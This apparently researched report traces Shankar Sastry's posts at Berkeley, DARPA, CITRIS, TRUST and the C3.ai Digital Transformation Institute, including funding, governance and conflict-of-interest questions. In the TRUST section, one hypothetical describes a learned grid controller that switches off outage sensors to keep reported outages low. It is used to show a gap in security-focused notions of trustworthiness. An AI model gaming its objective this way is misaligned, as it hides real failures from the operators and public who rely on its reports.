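# Shankar Sastry's institutional role in Berkeley AI, autonomy and digital-transformation research

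## Sastry's posts and what each one let him decide

S. Shankar Sastry is a control theorist and roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has run research organisations since 1996. Control theory is the mathematics of using feedback to keep a machine or process on course. An autopilot, for example, measures the difference between an aircraft's actual and desired headings and moves the rudder to correct it. By the 1990s many such controllers were programs running on networked computers, so control specialists also had to know something about software, communications and computer security. That breadth is probably why Sastry came to run institutes that span departments.

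Sastry took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1981, taught at MIT and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1983. *S. Shankar Sastry*, his biography on the website of CITRIS, an institute he once directed, lists research on autonomous aircraft, computer vision, remote robotic surgery and adaptive control, and credits him with more than 650 co-authored papers.

### The posts in order

| Post | Dates | The body |
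|---|---|---|
| Director, Electronics Research Laboratory | 1996–1999 | Berkeley unit for research in computing and electrical engineering |
| Director, Information Technology Office, DARPA | November 1999 – March 2001 | Computing office of the US defence research agency |
| Chair, Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences | January 2001 – June 2004 | Berkeley department |
| Director, CITRIS (Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society) | October 2004 – July 2007 | University of California institute spanning the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses |
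| Director, Blum Center for Developing Economies | from February 2007 | Berkeley centre concerned with global poverty |
| Dean, College of Engineering | July 2007 – June 2018 | Berkeley's engineering school |
| Co-director, C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute ("the Institute") | from March 2020 | Research consortium of universities and companies |
| Founding chancellor, Plaksha University | from November 2022 | Technology university in Mohali, India |

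Most of these dates come from the *Schedule 14A Proxy Statement* (2021) that C3.ai, the business software company that pledged the Institute's core cash, sent to shareholders before a vote on directors, including Sastry. The laboratory years come from the Computer History Museum's *Shankar Sastry*, and Plaksha University (2022) announced the chancellorship on November 3 of that year. CITRIS's pages differ slightly. Its *Meet Our Team* gives 2005 as the year Sastry started as director, and the CITRIS biography gives 2008 as the year he became dean. The 2008 date is almost certainly a mistake, because CITRIS congratulated him on the appointment in July 2007 in *Shankar Sastry Appointed Dean of Engineering* (2007).

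Some of Sastry's posts overlapped. He became department chair in January 2001, about two months before his time at DARPA ended, and he took up his Blum Center post before he became dean.

Sastry still held at least one of the posts in 2026. Plaksha University (2026), reporting on its July graduation ceremony, names him as chancellor. It also gives his title as Thomas Siebel Distinguished Professor of Computer Science, a Berkeley chair named after C3.ai's founder that he has held since January 2019. It is less clear whether he still holds his posts at the Blum Center and the Institute. C3.ai listed both as current in August 2021, but that listing is old, dating from the consortium's second year.

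### Four kinds of authority

The titles in the table sound alike, but they gave Sastry very different powers over research.

An office director at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) comes closest to choosing research outright. DARPA pays universities and companies to do research through programmes, each with its own manager. It describes its offices as loose groupings that it creates and disbands as its interests change. The DARPA Director sets an office's theme after talking with the Secretary of Defense and other senior officials. The office director recruits the programme managers and keeps them broadly on that theme. An office director therefore chooses and funds programmes within that theme, largely by picking managers who bring their own ideas.

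The director of a university research centre has a different sort of power, which comes from writing the proposal that wins the grant and then dividing the money among the researchers. Because the proposal fixes the main topics for years, this can be the strongest position for someone who wants to steer a field. Sastry held such a position at TRUST, the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology, while he also directed CITRIS. TRUST was a multi-university centre for computer security research, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Directors of some other centres have less power. The Electronics Research Laboratory covered computer science and every branch of electrical engineering, and professors in a unit that broad usually bring their own grants, which leaves the director with more administrative work than influence over research topics.

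Deans decide which departments can recruit and which must wait, who moves into a new building, and what to ask donors for. They do not control what professors study, and a professor with a federal grant can take up or drop a topic without asking the dean. A dean influences research slowly, through the people who arrive and the laboratories they get, so the influence is hard to trace afterwards. A department chair does a similar job on a smaller scale, with less money and more timetabling to do.

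The co-director of a consortium sets the topics of its calls for funding proposals, and applicants design the projects. The co-director therefore has a say in the broad topics that the member universities work on, but shares it with others. Berkeley and Illinois jointly host and manage the Institute, according to the University of Illinois' *C3.ai*, and R. Srikant, an electrical engineer, is the Illinois co-director. Grainger College of Engineering's launch announcement, *$367 million C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Launches* (2020), described Illinois faculty as leading the Institute "in collaboration with" Berkeley, a reminder that each campus may emphasize its own role. Karl H. Johansson of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm joined the Institute's executive committee as campus lead when KTH became the eighth university member, according to the Institute's announcement,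 *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Welcomes First International Consortium Member*.

The Plaksha post fits none of these types. The chancellor chairs the university's board, according to Plaksha University's *Board of Management* (2025), and vice-chancellor Rudra Pratap is a member. This is a university governance role with no direct bearing on research at Berkeley.

### The DARPA office, 1999 to 2001

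The Information Technology Office shows the first of these powers most clearly, because Sastry described its programmes himself while he was running it. He briefed the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee on February 25, 2000, and his slides, *Snapshot of ITO for PITAC* (Sastry, 2000), list six programmes under "autonomous and embedded systems". Their subjects include robot software, groups of small robots and the control of unmanned aircraft.

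The slides cover embedded software at length. This is software that runs inside a physical machine and has to match its timing. Sastry's examples were the F-22 fighter and the Crusader, an Army artillery system. Each of their subsystems had a separately designed real-time kernel (the core program that decides which task runs when) and its own schedule. Nobody knew how the subsystems would behave together, and Sastry blamed this for large cost overruns and poor performance. He put the cost of integration at 40 to 50 per cent, but did not say of what.

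One programme aimed at this problem was Model-Based Integration of Embedded Software (MoBIES). In its approach, an engineer first builds a model of the system's operating modes, functions, hardware and constraints. Analysis tools check the model, and generator programs then turn it into configuration tables for the hardware and operating system, and into the "glue code" that joins the parts. When the hardware changes, the engineer can revise the model and regenerate the glue code instead of patching it by hand.

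Software Enabled Control dealt more directly with autonomy. Its researchers were to build control methods for unmanned aircraft that could perform extreme manoeuvres, fly in close coordination and reconfigure themselves after an internal failure or an external threat. The Open Control Platform, a shared layer of software that different teams could reuse, sat between those methods and the aircraft's operating system. The slides list a live flight demonstration as part of the programme. The subject was familiar to a control theorist, since the programme treated switching between flight modes and continuous steering within each mode as a single mathematical problem, known as hybrid control.

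The dates suggest that MoBIES was not originally Sastry's idea. DARPA's *Model-Based Integration of Embedded Software (MoBIES)* (2002), a notice inviting proposals, puts the start of the programme in fiscal year 2000. That year began on October 1, 1999, a month before Sastry arrived, and officials plan a year's spending well ahead. The notice also names John Bay as programme manager and shows that DARPA was still seeking proposals a year after Sastry had left. In the 2000 briefing, Sastry did argue for the work and for a way of paying for it. He wanted DARPA to provide seed money and test the results on open defence platforms. Carmakers and other civilian industries would help steer the research, because he thought the companies selling design tools could not survive on defence customers alone.

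The budget points to growth during his time there, with some complications. The US Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001) has two lines that closely match these programmes:

| Budget line, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2000 | Fiscal 2001 | Fiscal 2002 (planned) | Fiscal 2003 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software for embedded systems | 7.7 | 17.8 | 27.7 | 12.0 |
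| Software for autonomous systems | 16.9 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 25.0 |

Funding for embedded software more than doubled in a year, while funding for autonomy at first fell. The fiscal 2002 figures are the most likely to reflect Sastry's preferences, since most of the planning for that year took place during his term. But the figures cover a whole budget line, so an office director's wishes can't be separated from those of the DARPA Director or the Pentagon. Planned funding for embedded software then falls, reaching zero in fiscal 2005, so any increase Sastry won for it did not last.

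New programmes could also begin outside the director's office, in discussions where Sastry was one of many contributors. *High Confidence Software & Systems* (Sastry, Gill and Koob, 2001), presented to the same presidential committee two months after Sastry left DARPA, summarises workshops run by a group that Helen Gill and Gary Koob co-chaired. The group coordinated work on dependable software across several federal agencies. At a workshop DARPA hosted in June 2000, aviation and software specialists agreed that checking aircraft software by testing cost too much, and that someone should propose a programme on the problem to DARPA's management. Another workshop, on medical devices, found that the Food and Drug Administration had about five people working on software certification.

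### Three terms and a test for credit

The DARPA briefings contain, under older names, most of the ideas that Sastry's later institutes worked on. One is the **cyber-physical system**, a physical system, such as a power grid or a car, run by networked computers. In a grid, sensors send voltage and power-flow measurements to a control room, where software computes what to switch and sends commands back to breakers and generators. In 2000 Sastry called these "embedded systems" and defined them as "information systems tightly integrated with physical processes".

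People can rely on a **trustworthy** computer system to stay secure, private and safe. If an attacker breaks into the network of a trustworthy grid, forged commands fail an identity check, households' meter readings stay confidential, and no command, forged or genuine, can push a transformer past its safe load. The word has not always covered all three qualities. In the 2001 briefing, Sastry and colleagues put trustworthiness alongside "assurance", meaning evidence that a system will behave as its designers intended, and gave safety and security, but not privacy, as the main foundations.

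A **resilient** system keeps working, or recovers, when it suffers faults or deliberate attacks. If an attacker shuts down a substation, the operators of a resilient grid can isolate it, keep power flowing elsewhere and bring the substation back. A grid that leaked every customer's meter readings but never lost power would be resilient but not trustworthy. Sastry came close to this idea in 2000, when he told the committee that the notion of correctness for large networks of embedded computers was moving from "getting it right" to "keeping it right". DARPA's plans a year later included a programme on intrusion-tolerant systems, which are designed on the assumption that some attackers will get in.

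Sastry's posts gave him very different powers, so holding one while something good happened is not enough to earn him credit for it. From here on, a result counts as Sastry's only if a document shows that he proposed, chose or funded it. MoBIES meets this test only in part. The 2000 slides show him making the case for such work as head of the office that ran the programme, but no document shows that he conceived it. Speeches do not meet the test. In July 2026 Sastry told Plaksha's graduates that their greatest challenge would be "ensuring safety, alignment, and the collective societal good". The remark is good evidence of what he thinks matters now, but it did not start a project.

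The test misses influence that leaves no written record, such as a conversation that changes a colleague's plans, so it will tend to understate a dean's influence. It can also overstate the influence of a director whose name is on documents that other people wrote. A grant on which Sastry was principal investigator, the researcher who leads a funded project and is responsible for it, is therefore stronger evidence than an announcement that only gives his title.

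## CITRIS and the College of Engineering, 2004 to 2018

### How California paid for CITRIS

CITRIS grew out of a plan to use university research to start new industries in California. In January 2000 Governor Gray Davis promised to seek $300 million for three new institutes at the University of California. Physics Today quoted his argument that Silicon Valley and the biotechnology industry had not existed a few decades earlier, and that the institutes would produce similar breakthroughs. The campuses entered six proposals in a peer-reviewed competition. In December Davis announced three winners, in nanotechnology, biotechnology and telecommunications, according to the University of California. CITRIS was not among them, but Davis's next budget proposed money for it as a fourth institute, and the state established it in 2001.

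The argument for CITRIS was mostly about infrastructure. CITRIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written while state funding was still only a proposal, describes information technology as poorly suited to public problems such as energy, transport and earthquake safety. It warns that without investment, California could end up with a fragile, disaster-prone information infrastructure. CITRIS was therefore already aiming for reliable and secure systems about four years before Sastry took over.

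California law, reproduced in Public.Law's *CA Educ Code Section 92901*, requires the university to find at least two dollars from other sources for every dollar the state appropriates for the institutes. CITRIS was seeking $100 million from the state, so it needed $200 million from elsewhere. Companies and private donors had pledged more than $170 million by early 2001, but almost all of them made their gifts conditional on the state's $100 million.

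The law spread the $100 million for CITRIS, the fourth institute, over four years, with $20 million in each of the first two and $30 million in each of the last two, according to the text published by Justia. No more than 5 per cent of each year's appropriation, or $1.5 million in a $30 million year, could go on operating costs. The rest was for capital spending, such as buildings.

Sastry arrived at CITRIS just as its founding money was due to end. The last state instalment was for the fiscal year ending in June 2005. *UC Berkeley to lead $19 million NSF center on cybersecurity research*, a news release of April 11, 2005, puts his appointment in the previous week, which supports 2005 over 2004 as the year he started. Others had already won the state's money and most of the matching pledges, and Sastry's job was to fill the institute with research that other funders would pay for.

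The institutes still work broadly this way. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on the budget, put their combined core funding from state and campus funds at $16.6 million in 2021. Federal grants, donations and other outside money pay for particular research projects, which limits a director's choice of topics. CITRIS's director also worked with senior people on the other campuses. For example, CITRIS's *June ’07 Newsletter* (2007) reported that Thomas Nesbitt, a rural health specialist at Davis, became CITRIS's chief scientist there in June 2007.

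### What CITRIS worked on under Sastry

Sastry's letters to CITRIS's supporters suggest which themes interested him. In CITRIS's *December ’05 Newsletter* (2005), he called TRUST, his new computer security centre, a subject "very near to my heart". In the *June 2006 Newsletter* (2006), he described a partnership with Helios, a project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to find a sustainable alternative to fossil fuels. Helios would do the basic science, and CITRIS would work with its industrial sponsors to turn the results into products and large energy systems. In June 2007, weeks before he became dean, Sastry invited supporters to a meeting in London on communications, energy, future networks and services.

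Security and energy were both part of the case for CITRIS in 2001, so these letters show continuity more than a change of direction. They also show that CITRIS was too broad for any single director to have planned all of it. In an undated message in *Committed to Energy, Environment, and Society*, acting director Wright lists healthcare, services and "intelligent infrastructure" among five main areas, and counts wireless sensor networks as CITRIS's major success.

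Artificial intelligence and aviation are more visible at CITRIS today. Its concerns include robotics, "inclusive intelligence" and the future of work under automation, and its 2026 website lists aviation as a research area with its own consortium. Costas Spanos was director in 2020, when the C3.ai Institute took offices in CITRIS's headquarters, according to CITRIS's *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute launched with COVID-19 call*.

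### TRUST

TRUST is the clearest example of an initiative that Sastry started at Berkeley. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the award on April 11, 2005, with Sastry as principal investigator and director. TRUST was one of two Science and Technology Centers that NSF funded that year. These are large research centers that usually join several universities. NSF expected to pay nearly $19 million over five years, with a possible five-year extension for another $20 million.

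Berkeley's seven partners were Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Mills College, San Jose State, Smith College, Stanford and Vanderbilt. The $19 million, split between the eight members over five years, came to less than $4 million a year for the whole centre. Vanderbilt University (2005) put its own share at $3 million over the five years. Fred Schneider, a Cornell computer scientist, was chief scientist, and Ruzena Bajcsy, Sastry's predecessor at CITRIS, ran the education programme. The companies involved included Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. A research consortium that included Boeing, General Motors and Raytheon also took part.

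In *A matter of TRUST*, an interview published by CITRIS, Sastry said that scientists and engineers had built the internet for people like themselves and assumed that everyone on it would behave. Criminals had since joined, and nobody could scrap the network and start again. Early security research tried to keep attackers out, and later work tried to detect them and limit the damage. He wanted the TRUST centre to take a new approach, "operating through attacks", which meant keeping essential systems running after an attacker had got in.

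In a gas pipeline, for example, a firewall is meant to keep intruders out of the control network. If one gets through, detection software can raise an alarm and cut off the infected computer. But if that computer also controlled a pumping station, cutting it off might stop the gas. A pipeline built on Sastry's principle would have other controllers ready to take over, though it might deliver less gas for a while. Engineers call this "graceful degradation", which is the same idea as resilience and resembles the intrusion-tolerant systems in DARPA's plans a few years earlier.

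The centre had several test beds for trying out such defences. One was a replica of the internet at 1/64th scale, meant for work on wireless networks and on worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. On a replica, researchers can release the same worm with and without a defence and compare how far it spreads, which they couldn't responsibly do on the real internet. Other test beds dealt with the devices that monitor oil and gas pipelines and power grids, and with networks of wireless sensors.

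CITRIS's *TRUST* lists the centre's research areas, and they go well beyond pipelines:

- The security and privacy of electronic medical records.
- Web security, including ways for users to prove who they are, safer browsers and the detection of malicious software.
- Defences that protect applications from network attacks, including old programs that an attacker has already compromised.
- Incentives and policies that would lead organisations to invest in security.
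- Secure hardware, sturdier software and critical systems that survive attacks.

The work on incentives addressed the problem of getting companies to adopt the centre's ideas. Sastry said the research would be irrelevant if companies such as Cisco and HP did not build those ideas into their routers and Microsoft did not use them in its products, because everyone is exposed to those systems. That is a fair reason for having so many companies as partners. It also sets a demanding standard that good papers alone would not meet.

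Sastry gave privacy equal weight with technology. He described an internet provider that offers to protect its customers but needs to see everything on their computers to do so. The provider might then store that data and search it for trends in customers' behaviour. It could stop every attack and still abuse its access, a problem that a purely technical account of security would miss. In their 2001 briefing, Sastry and colleagues had based trustworthiness mainly on safety and security, so the idea had broadened by the time TRUST opened.

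It still did not address whether a system that learns its behaviour has learned to pursue the right goal, a question now central to AI safety. The threats in TRUST's plans are attackers, malfunctions, careless design and companies that misuse data. Suppose a power company trains a controller to keep the number of reported outages low, and the controller learns to switch off the sensors that report them. The defences on TRUST's list would not catch this, because there is no intruder, no data leaks and every component works as built. The omission is understandable in a centre planned in 2005, when engineers wrote most control software by hand, but TRUST's kind of trustworthiness is only part of what people mean by trustworthy AI.

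Sastry continued to run TRUST after he became dean. He explained on Federal News Radio that the centre's purpose was to study how computer networks and physical infrastructure depend on each other (TRUST, *Shankar Sastry interviewed on Federal News Radio*, 2009). The ERC Association's *Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology* now lists TRUST as a "graduated" NSF centre, with Sastry as its director.

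TRUST counts as Sastry's under the test for credit. He was principal investigator on the grant, and its abstract, available from Grantome, describes a mix of computer security, economics, public policy and training close to the one he outlined in interviews. Schneider and the other investigators share the credit for the research plan. The evidence for the centre's practical effect is weaker. It consists mostly of plans and statements of purpose, while Sastry's own standard was whether the products people use became safer.

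### What Sastry did as dean

Sastry's eleven years as dean are harder to assess than his time at TRUST, but he was a principal investigator, with Phil Kaminsky and Kara Nelson, on a University of California hiring project called *Advancing Faculty Diversity in Berkeley Engineering*. It ran in 2017–18, when the college planned substantial hiring. The project aimed to attract a wider range of applicants, reduce bias in judging them, and improve interviews and recruiting. It also required applicants to show contributions to equity and inclusion.

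This is good evidence that a dean used his influence over hiring, and it could have changed who taught engineering at Berkeley for decades. It has no direct connection with AI or security, though, because a subject-neutral hiring project could bring in specialists from any engineering field.

Tsu-Jae King Liu, who succeeded Sastry as dean in 2018, co-founded the Women in Technology Initiative on the college's behalf in 2017, according to CITRIS's *Tsu-Jae King Liu named new dean of Berkeley Engineering*. Her co-founder was Camille Crittenden, the deputy director of CITRIS. Sastry was dean at the time and had once directed CITRIS, so the initiative could easily be misattributed to him.

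### The Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute

The most disputed project of Sastry's deanship was a joint institute with Tsinghua University, a leading Chinese science and engineering university, and the city of Shenzhen. Berkeley's chancellor, Nicholas Dirks, signed the first agreement in 2014 with Tsinghua's president and Shenzhen's mayor. Sastry said in the announcement, carried by the trade magazine Lab Manager, that the institute would build on the college's research centres and its partnerships in Shanghai and Singapore. Connie Chang-Hasnain, one of the college's associate deans, organised the planning workshop and became the institute's first faculty lead. Sastry's office was therefore closely involved and he supported the project publicly, but it does not follow that he proposed it or negotiated its terms.

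The Regents, who govern the University of California, considered those terms in July 2015. The minutes of the UC Regents' *Committee on Educational Policy* (2015) set out an institute owned half by each university:

| Party | What it would contribute | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Research expertise, mentoring of graduate students and use of its name | 4 |
| Tsinghua University | Its own researchers and students; a US foundation tied to Tsinghua would pay $22 million over five years for activities in Berkeley | 4 |
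| Shenzhen city government | About $52 million at first, including $21 million for buildings and equipment | 3 |

The foundation was needed because China barred its government from sending money abroad for students or facilities, but Tsinghua's alumni could raise it in the United States. Berkeley would put in no cash and could leave with 90 days' notice. Its core faculty would spend eight weeks each summer in Shenzhen, teaching and advising laboratories. The institute would start with centres for energy and the environment, for information technology and data science, and for medicine.

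Regent Makarechian was worried about who would control the institute. Tsinghua and Shenzhen would together have seven of the eleven votes, enough to decide anything that needed only a simple majority. Patrick Schlesinger, an assistant vice chancellor at Berkeley, replied that the annual budget and operating plan would need a larger majority, and that directors from both universities would run the institute from day to day. Makarechian pointed out that the budget vote came only once a year. He also asked why Berkeley wanted to take part, and Dirks cited the funding for facilities and equipment that Berkeley's researchers were eager to use.

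Schlesinger also said that a consultant on export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, was checking every project the institute considered and would continue to do so, and that the institute would do only fundamental research and publish all of it. The committee approved the plan. In October the university's president, Janet Napolitano, authorised Berkeley's chancellor to sign the documents, in the University of California's *Delegation of Authority* (2015). People above the dean thus made every formal decision. It would be unfair to blame Sastry for things that merely happened while he was dean if he gets no credit for them.

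Congress took up the matter eight years later, in July 2023, when Sastry was no longer dean. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) and the House education committee sent Berkeley a letter with 23 questions. The letter does not mention Sastry. The committees objected to research on lidar (which measures distances with laser light), vibration sensors, soft robots and advanced chip design, on the grounds that China's military could use the results. They also objected to the institute's partners. Huawei, which is on a US government list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, had a representative on the institute's industrial advisory board. Some Berkeley professors who taught at the institute had received research money from DARPA and the US Navy.

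The partners, particularly in AI, are a stronger part of this case than the research subjects. Lidar, for instance, is a common sensor on self-driving cars, and almost any advance in robotics or chips could interest an army. After a year's investigation, the committees alleged in September 2024 that researchers at the institute had worked with Tencent on AI and with Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which specialises in AI. The university told the committees that it had stopped all projects with Huawei in July 2019.

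Katherine Yelick, Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, gave the university's main reply in an Associated Press story, which Macau Daily Times ran as *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says* (2024). She said that Berkeley's researchers took part only in work whose results are openly published, and that the university knew of no Berkeley research at the institute done for any other purpose. Berkeley also said that it did not oversee research there by people it did not employ, and that it was giving up its ownership. By October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP considered the partnership over, according to its *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025).

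Yelick's reply may well be accurate about Berkeley's own staff, but it is hard to reconcile with what Schlesinger told the Regents in 2015, that a consultant would check every project. In 2024 Berkeley acknowledged that it did not oversee some of the institute's research at all, which confirmed Makarechian's worry about control.

A separate dispute concerns the federal law requiring universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. In the House letter, lawmakers accused Berkeley of failing to report both the money from Tsinghua's foundation and a reported $220 million that Shenzhen had agreed to spend on a campus there. The U.S. Department of Education opened an investigation on April 25, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Launches Probe Into UC Berkeley Over Foreign Funding*, 2025). The department said Berkeley had admitted in 2023 to leaving millions of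 dollars of foreign government money out of its reports. According to Newsday, Berkeley denied the government's claims and said it had been cooperating with federal inquiries for two years.

The two sides may partly be counting different things. The $220 million was for a campus in China, while the $22 million was for work in Berkeley and came through a foundation registered in the United States. An admitted failure to report millions is still a lapse, whatever the correct total. Federal interest in Berkeley's foreign ties has since widened. In August 2026 the Department of War told Berkeley and 29 other universities to hand over information about foreign collaborations or risk losing funding (Ruskin 2026, *Trump's Department of War Orders Audit of Cal*).

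## How the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute was paid for and governed

C3.ai, Microsoft and a group of American universities and laboratories launched the Institute in March 2020 to develop what they called the "science of digital transformation". The Institute's *The New Science of Digital Transformation* defines the subject broadly, as a combination of AI, cloud computing, connected sensors and data analytics with organisational behaviour, public policy and ethics.

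### What the new science would study

In his August 2021 slides, *Digital Transformation of Societal Systems*, Sastry used a traffic example that he credited to Alex Bayen, a Berkeley engineer. A route-finding app offers each driver the quickest route, and some take it. They save time while few people use the app, but as more people use it, local streets fill with through traffic. Residents and city governments blame particular apps and start to resist, and elected officials have no real policy to help them.

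Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes by motorway and 25 minutes through a residential neighbourhood. The first hundred drivers to leave the motorway save five minutes each, but if three thousand do the same, the neighbourhood jams and the short cut takes 40 minutes. The navigation apps haven't malfunctioned, but as Sastry points out in his slides, they don't generally forecast how their own advice will affect the road network or have access to rival apps' advice.

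This is a feedback problem, a kind that control theorists often study. It is difficult because the system includes drivers who can ignore the advice, companies that compete with each other and councils that can close a street. Better software could improve the forecasts, but someone would still have to decide whether rival apps must share data and how much traffic a neighbourhood should tolerate. The need for these decisions is the best argument for including public policy in the Institute's research.

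Sastry's other main example was the electricity grid. More detailed meter readings help a utility control the grid efficiently, but they also reveal more about the household, such as its likely income. The slides propose service contracts that vary with the detail of the data collected, so that customers could choose how much to reveal. Privacy was already part of TRUST's work in 2005.

"Digital transformation" was also a marketing term for C3.ai. Thomas Siebel, its founder and chief executive, published the book *Digital Transformation* in 2019. In the *Prospectus* (2020) for its public share offering, C3.ai told investors that it wanted to establish "thought leadership" in the subject. The traffic problem is real regardless of the label, but the Institute's name closely matched its main funder's sales message from the start.

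### The money

C3.ai pledged $57.25 million in cash over the first five years. C3.ai and Microsoft were to contribute another $310 million in kind, according to UChicago CS's *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Announces CFP to Advance AI for Energy*. Cash made up about 16 per cent of the advertised $367 million total.

| Contribution | From | Advertised value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | C3.ai | $57.25 million over five years |
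| Software, cloud computing, storage and technical resources | C3.ai and Microsoft | $310 million |
| Partner fees | Each industry partner | $100,000 a year |

The in-kind support included unlimited use of the C3 AI Suite (C3.ai's tools for building AI applications) and free access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The universities added time on two supercomputers, Blue Waters in Illinois and Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

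The value of the $310 million is hard to determine. It was nearly twice C3.ai's total revenue of $156.7 million for the year to April 2020, although Microsoft was to supply part of it. Software companies can quickly reach large figures by valuing licences at the price a customer would pay. C3.ai's average subscription contract that year was worth $12.1 million. At that price, one licence for each of the nine member institutions would have added up to more than $100 million, but providing them would have cost C3.ai far less.

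The in-kind support was useful because cloud computing is an expense in machine-learning research, but it couldn't be used to pay doctoral students. The cash is a better measure of how much new research the Institute could support. It averaged $11.45 million a year, about three times what the National Science Foundation planned to spend annually on TRUST. It was also a large commitment for C3.ai, about 7 per cent of its annual revenue at a time when it was losing money.

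The pledge was less firm than the announcements implied. In the notes to its accounts in the *Prospectus*, C3.ai said it could pay in cash, publicly traded securities or other property of the same value. Future payments also depended on the Institute meeting specific requirements each year. Federal agencies can cut off grants too, but here a company with products to sell set the yearly conditions.

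The Institute had several fixed uses for the money besides research grants:

- $750,000 a year for each of the two host universities, to bring in visiting scholars.
- Up to ten awards a year of up to $50,000 each, for developing new courses.
- Up to $750,000 a year for outreach, including a symposium, newsletters and a website.

These add up to at most $2.75 million a year, or about a quarter of the average annual pledge. That would leave around $8.7 million a year for research grants and running costs.

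C3.ai told investors that the Institute would introduce its software to "potentially thousands" of researchers and students, and help make that software the standard for large AI applications in business. Students who learn one company's tools at university may well ask for them at work, so C3.ai could benefit from the Institute even if none of the projects produced anything it could sell. Many companies support universities for this reason, and it does not make the research bad.

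### Members and managers

In December 2020 the institute's members were its two hosts, Berkeley and Illinois, along with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, the University of Chicago, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which is part of Illinois. KTH joined later as the tenth member.

Sastry and Srikant were the co-directors, and each host university also supplied a co-chief scientist. Berkeley's was Costas Spanos, who also directed CITRIS. Illinois's was the computer scientist Tandy Warnow, according to the University of Illinois' *New artificial intelligence consortium at U of I pledges to fight COVID-19* (2020).

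Sastry's 2021 slides include a chart of an advisory board and an executive committee. The layout suggests that Siebel and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, sat on the advisory board with the two co-directors. The executive committee appears to have had ten members: the co-directors, the chief scientists and a "campus lead" from each of the other six universities. All ten were academics, so on paper the universities made the decisions with advice from the companies.

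But Siebel had ties to many of the people and institutions involved. Sastry's chair at Berkeley is named after him, as is the Stanford chair held by Christopher Manning, the campus lead there. Siebel earned three degrees from Illinois and sat on boards of the engineering colleges at both host universities. With these connections, he did not need a vote on the executive committee to make his views known.

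The industry partners each paid $100,000 a year. In return, they could work with the Institute's researchers, attend its conference and short courses, and offer their own data for research with personal details removed. A March 2022 press release on Business Wire lists AstraZeneca, Baker Hughes and Shell as partners. Three such fees total $300,000 a year, much less than C3.ai's pledge. Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company, also had close ties to C3.ai. It resold C3.ai's software and owned more than 5 per cent of the company's shares, and its chief executive sat on C3.ai's board.

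### From a call to an award

The two host universities managed the calls for proposals. A call set a broad theme, such as the pandemic or energy and climate security, and listed possible topics beneath it. Researchers at the member institutions then applied.

The Institute favoured projects that crossed disciplines and involved more than one institution. This gave members a reason to work together and suited the Institute's subject, since a study of route-finding apps might need a traffic engineer, an economist and someone who understands city government. The awards were in practice seed money. The Institute encouraged winners to make breakthroughs and use their results to seek larger grants from federal agencies and others.

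Sastry's slides describe the selection as "Reviewed and awarded by university leads", which probably means the executive committee or people it chose. Neither the slides nor the Institute's description of its award programme mentions reviewers from outside the consortium. Academics judged the proposals, but it is unclear whether this was peer review in the usual sense, by experts with no stake in the outcome. The member universities had a stake because their own researchers were the applicants.

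Each award lasted 12 months. C3.ai told investors in 2020 that the Institute made up to 26 awards a year of $100,000 to $500,000 each, while Sastry's slides gave an upper limit of $250,000. One-year grants let the Institute change direction quickly, as it did when it devoted its first call to COVID-19. They are less suited to problems that take years to solve, and a doctoral student usually needs funding for much longer than a year.

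Winners had to publish their results during the award period and make their methods and software available to anyone without charge. The Digital Transformation Institute describes these results as being "in the public domain (non-exclusive royalty-free)", although a royalty-free licence is an owner's permission to use work without charge, and work in the public domain has no owner. Under either arrangement, C3.ai could not keep a discovery to itself. The rule did not make the C3 AI Suite free, so other people could copy the code of a program built on the suite but might need to buy C3.ai's software to run it.

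### Sastry's position at C3.ai

Sastry joined C3.ai's board in January 2009, the month the company was founded. He had been on the board for 11 years when he became co-director of the Institute, and for most of that time he was also dean of engineering at Berkeley.

On December 8, 2020, as C3.ai prepared to go public, Sastry declared his holdings in the company to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in a filing listed as SEC's *Form 3* (2020). FinancialReports' *C3.ai, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2020* (2020) shows that he owned 74,640 shares and had options to buy about 570,000 more, at prices from $0.60 to $11.16. At the planned offering price of $42, his shares were worth about $3.1 million, and he would have gained about $21.5 million from the options if he could have exercised them all and sold the shares at once. Some of the options had not vested, so he had not yet earned the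 right to keep them.

Most of the options vested at 5 per cent a quarter, as long as Sastry stayed on the board and attended its regular meeting. This gave him a financial reason to remain a director. Siebel was to control about 72 per cent of the shareholders' votes after the sale, so in practice Sastry's re-election depended on Siebel.

C3.ai paid its outside directors in options instead of cash. In August 2020, five months after the Institute's launch, the board granted Sastry options over 100,833 shares. It gave the same number to Richard Levin and Condoleezza Rice, two directors with no post at the Institute, so Sastry's options do not seem to have been a reward for running it.

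*Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2021), the company's proxy statement, shows that Sastry was still a director that August and was standing for another term, to run until 2024. He then held 24,640 shares, 50,000 fewer than the previous December, and about 570,000 options, of which 309,965 had vested. The proxy statement does not explain the drop in shares. His stake was less than 1 per cent of the company, too small to give him any control over C3.ai, though most people would consider it a significant sum.

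C3.ai's board judged Sastry "independent" under New York Stock Exchange rules in both 2020 and 2021, meaning that he had no relationship that would interfere with his judgement as a director. The rule is meant to protect shareholders from directors who are too close to a company's managers, not to establish whether a professor is independent of the company when awarding university research money.

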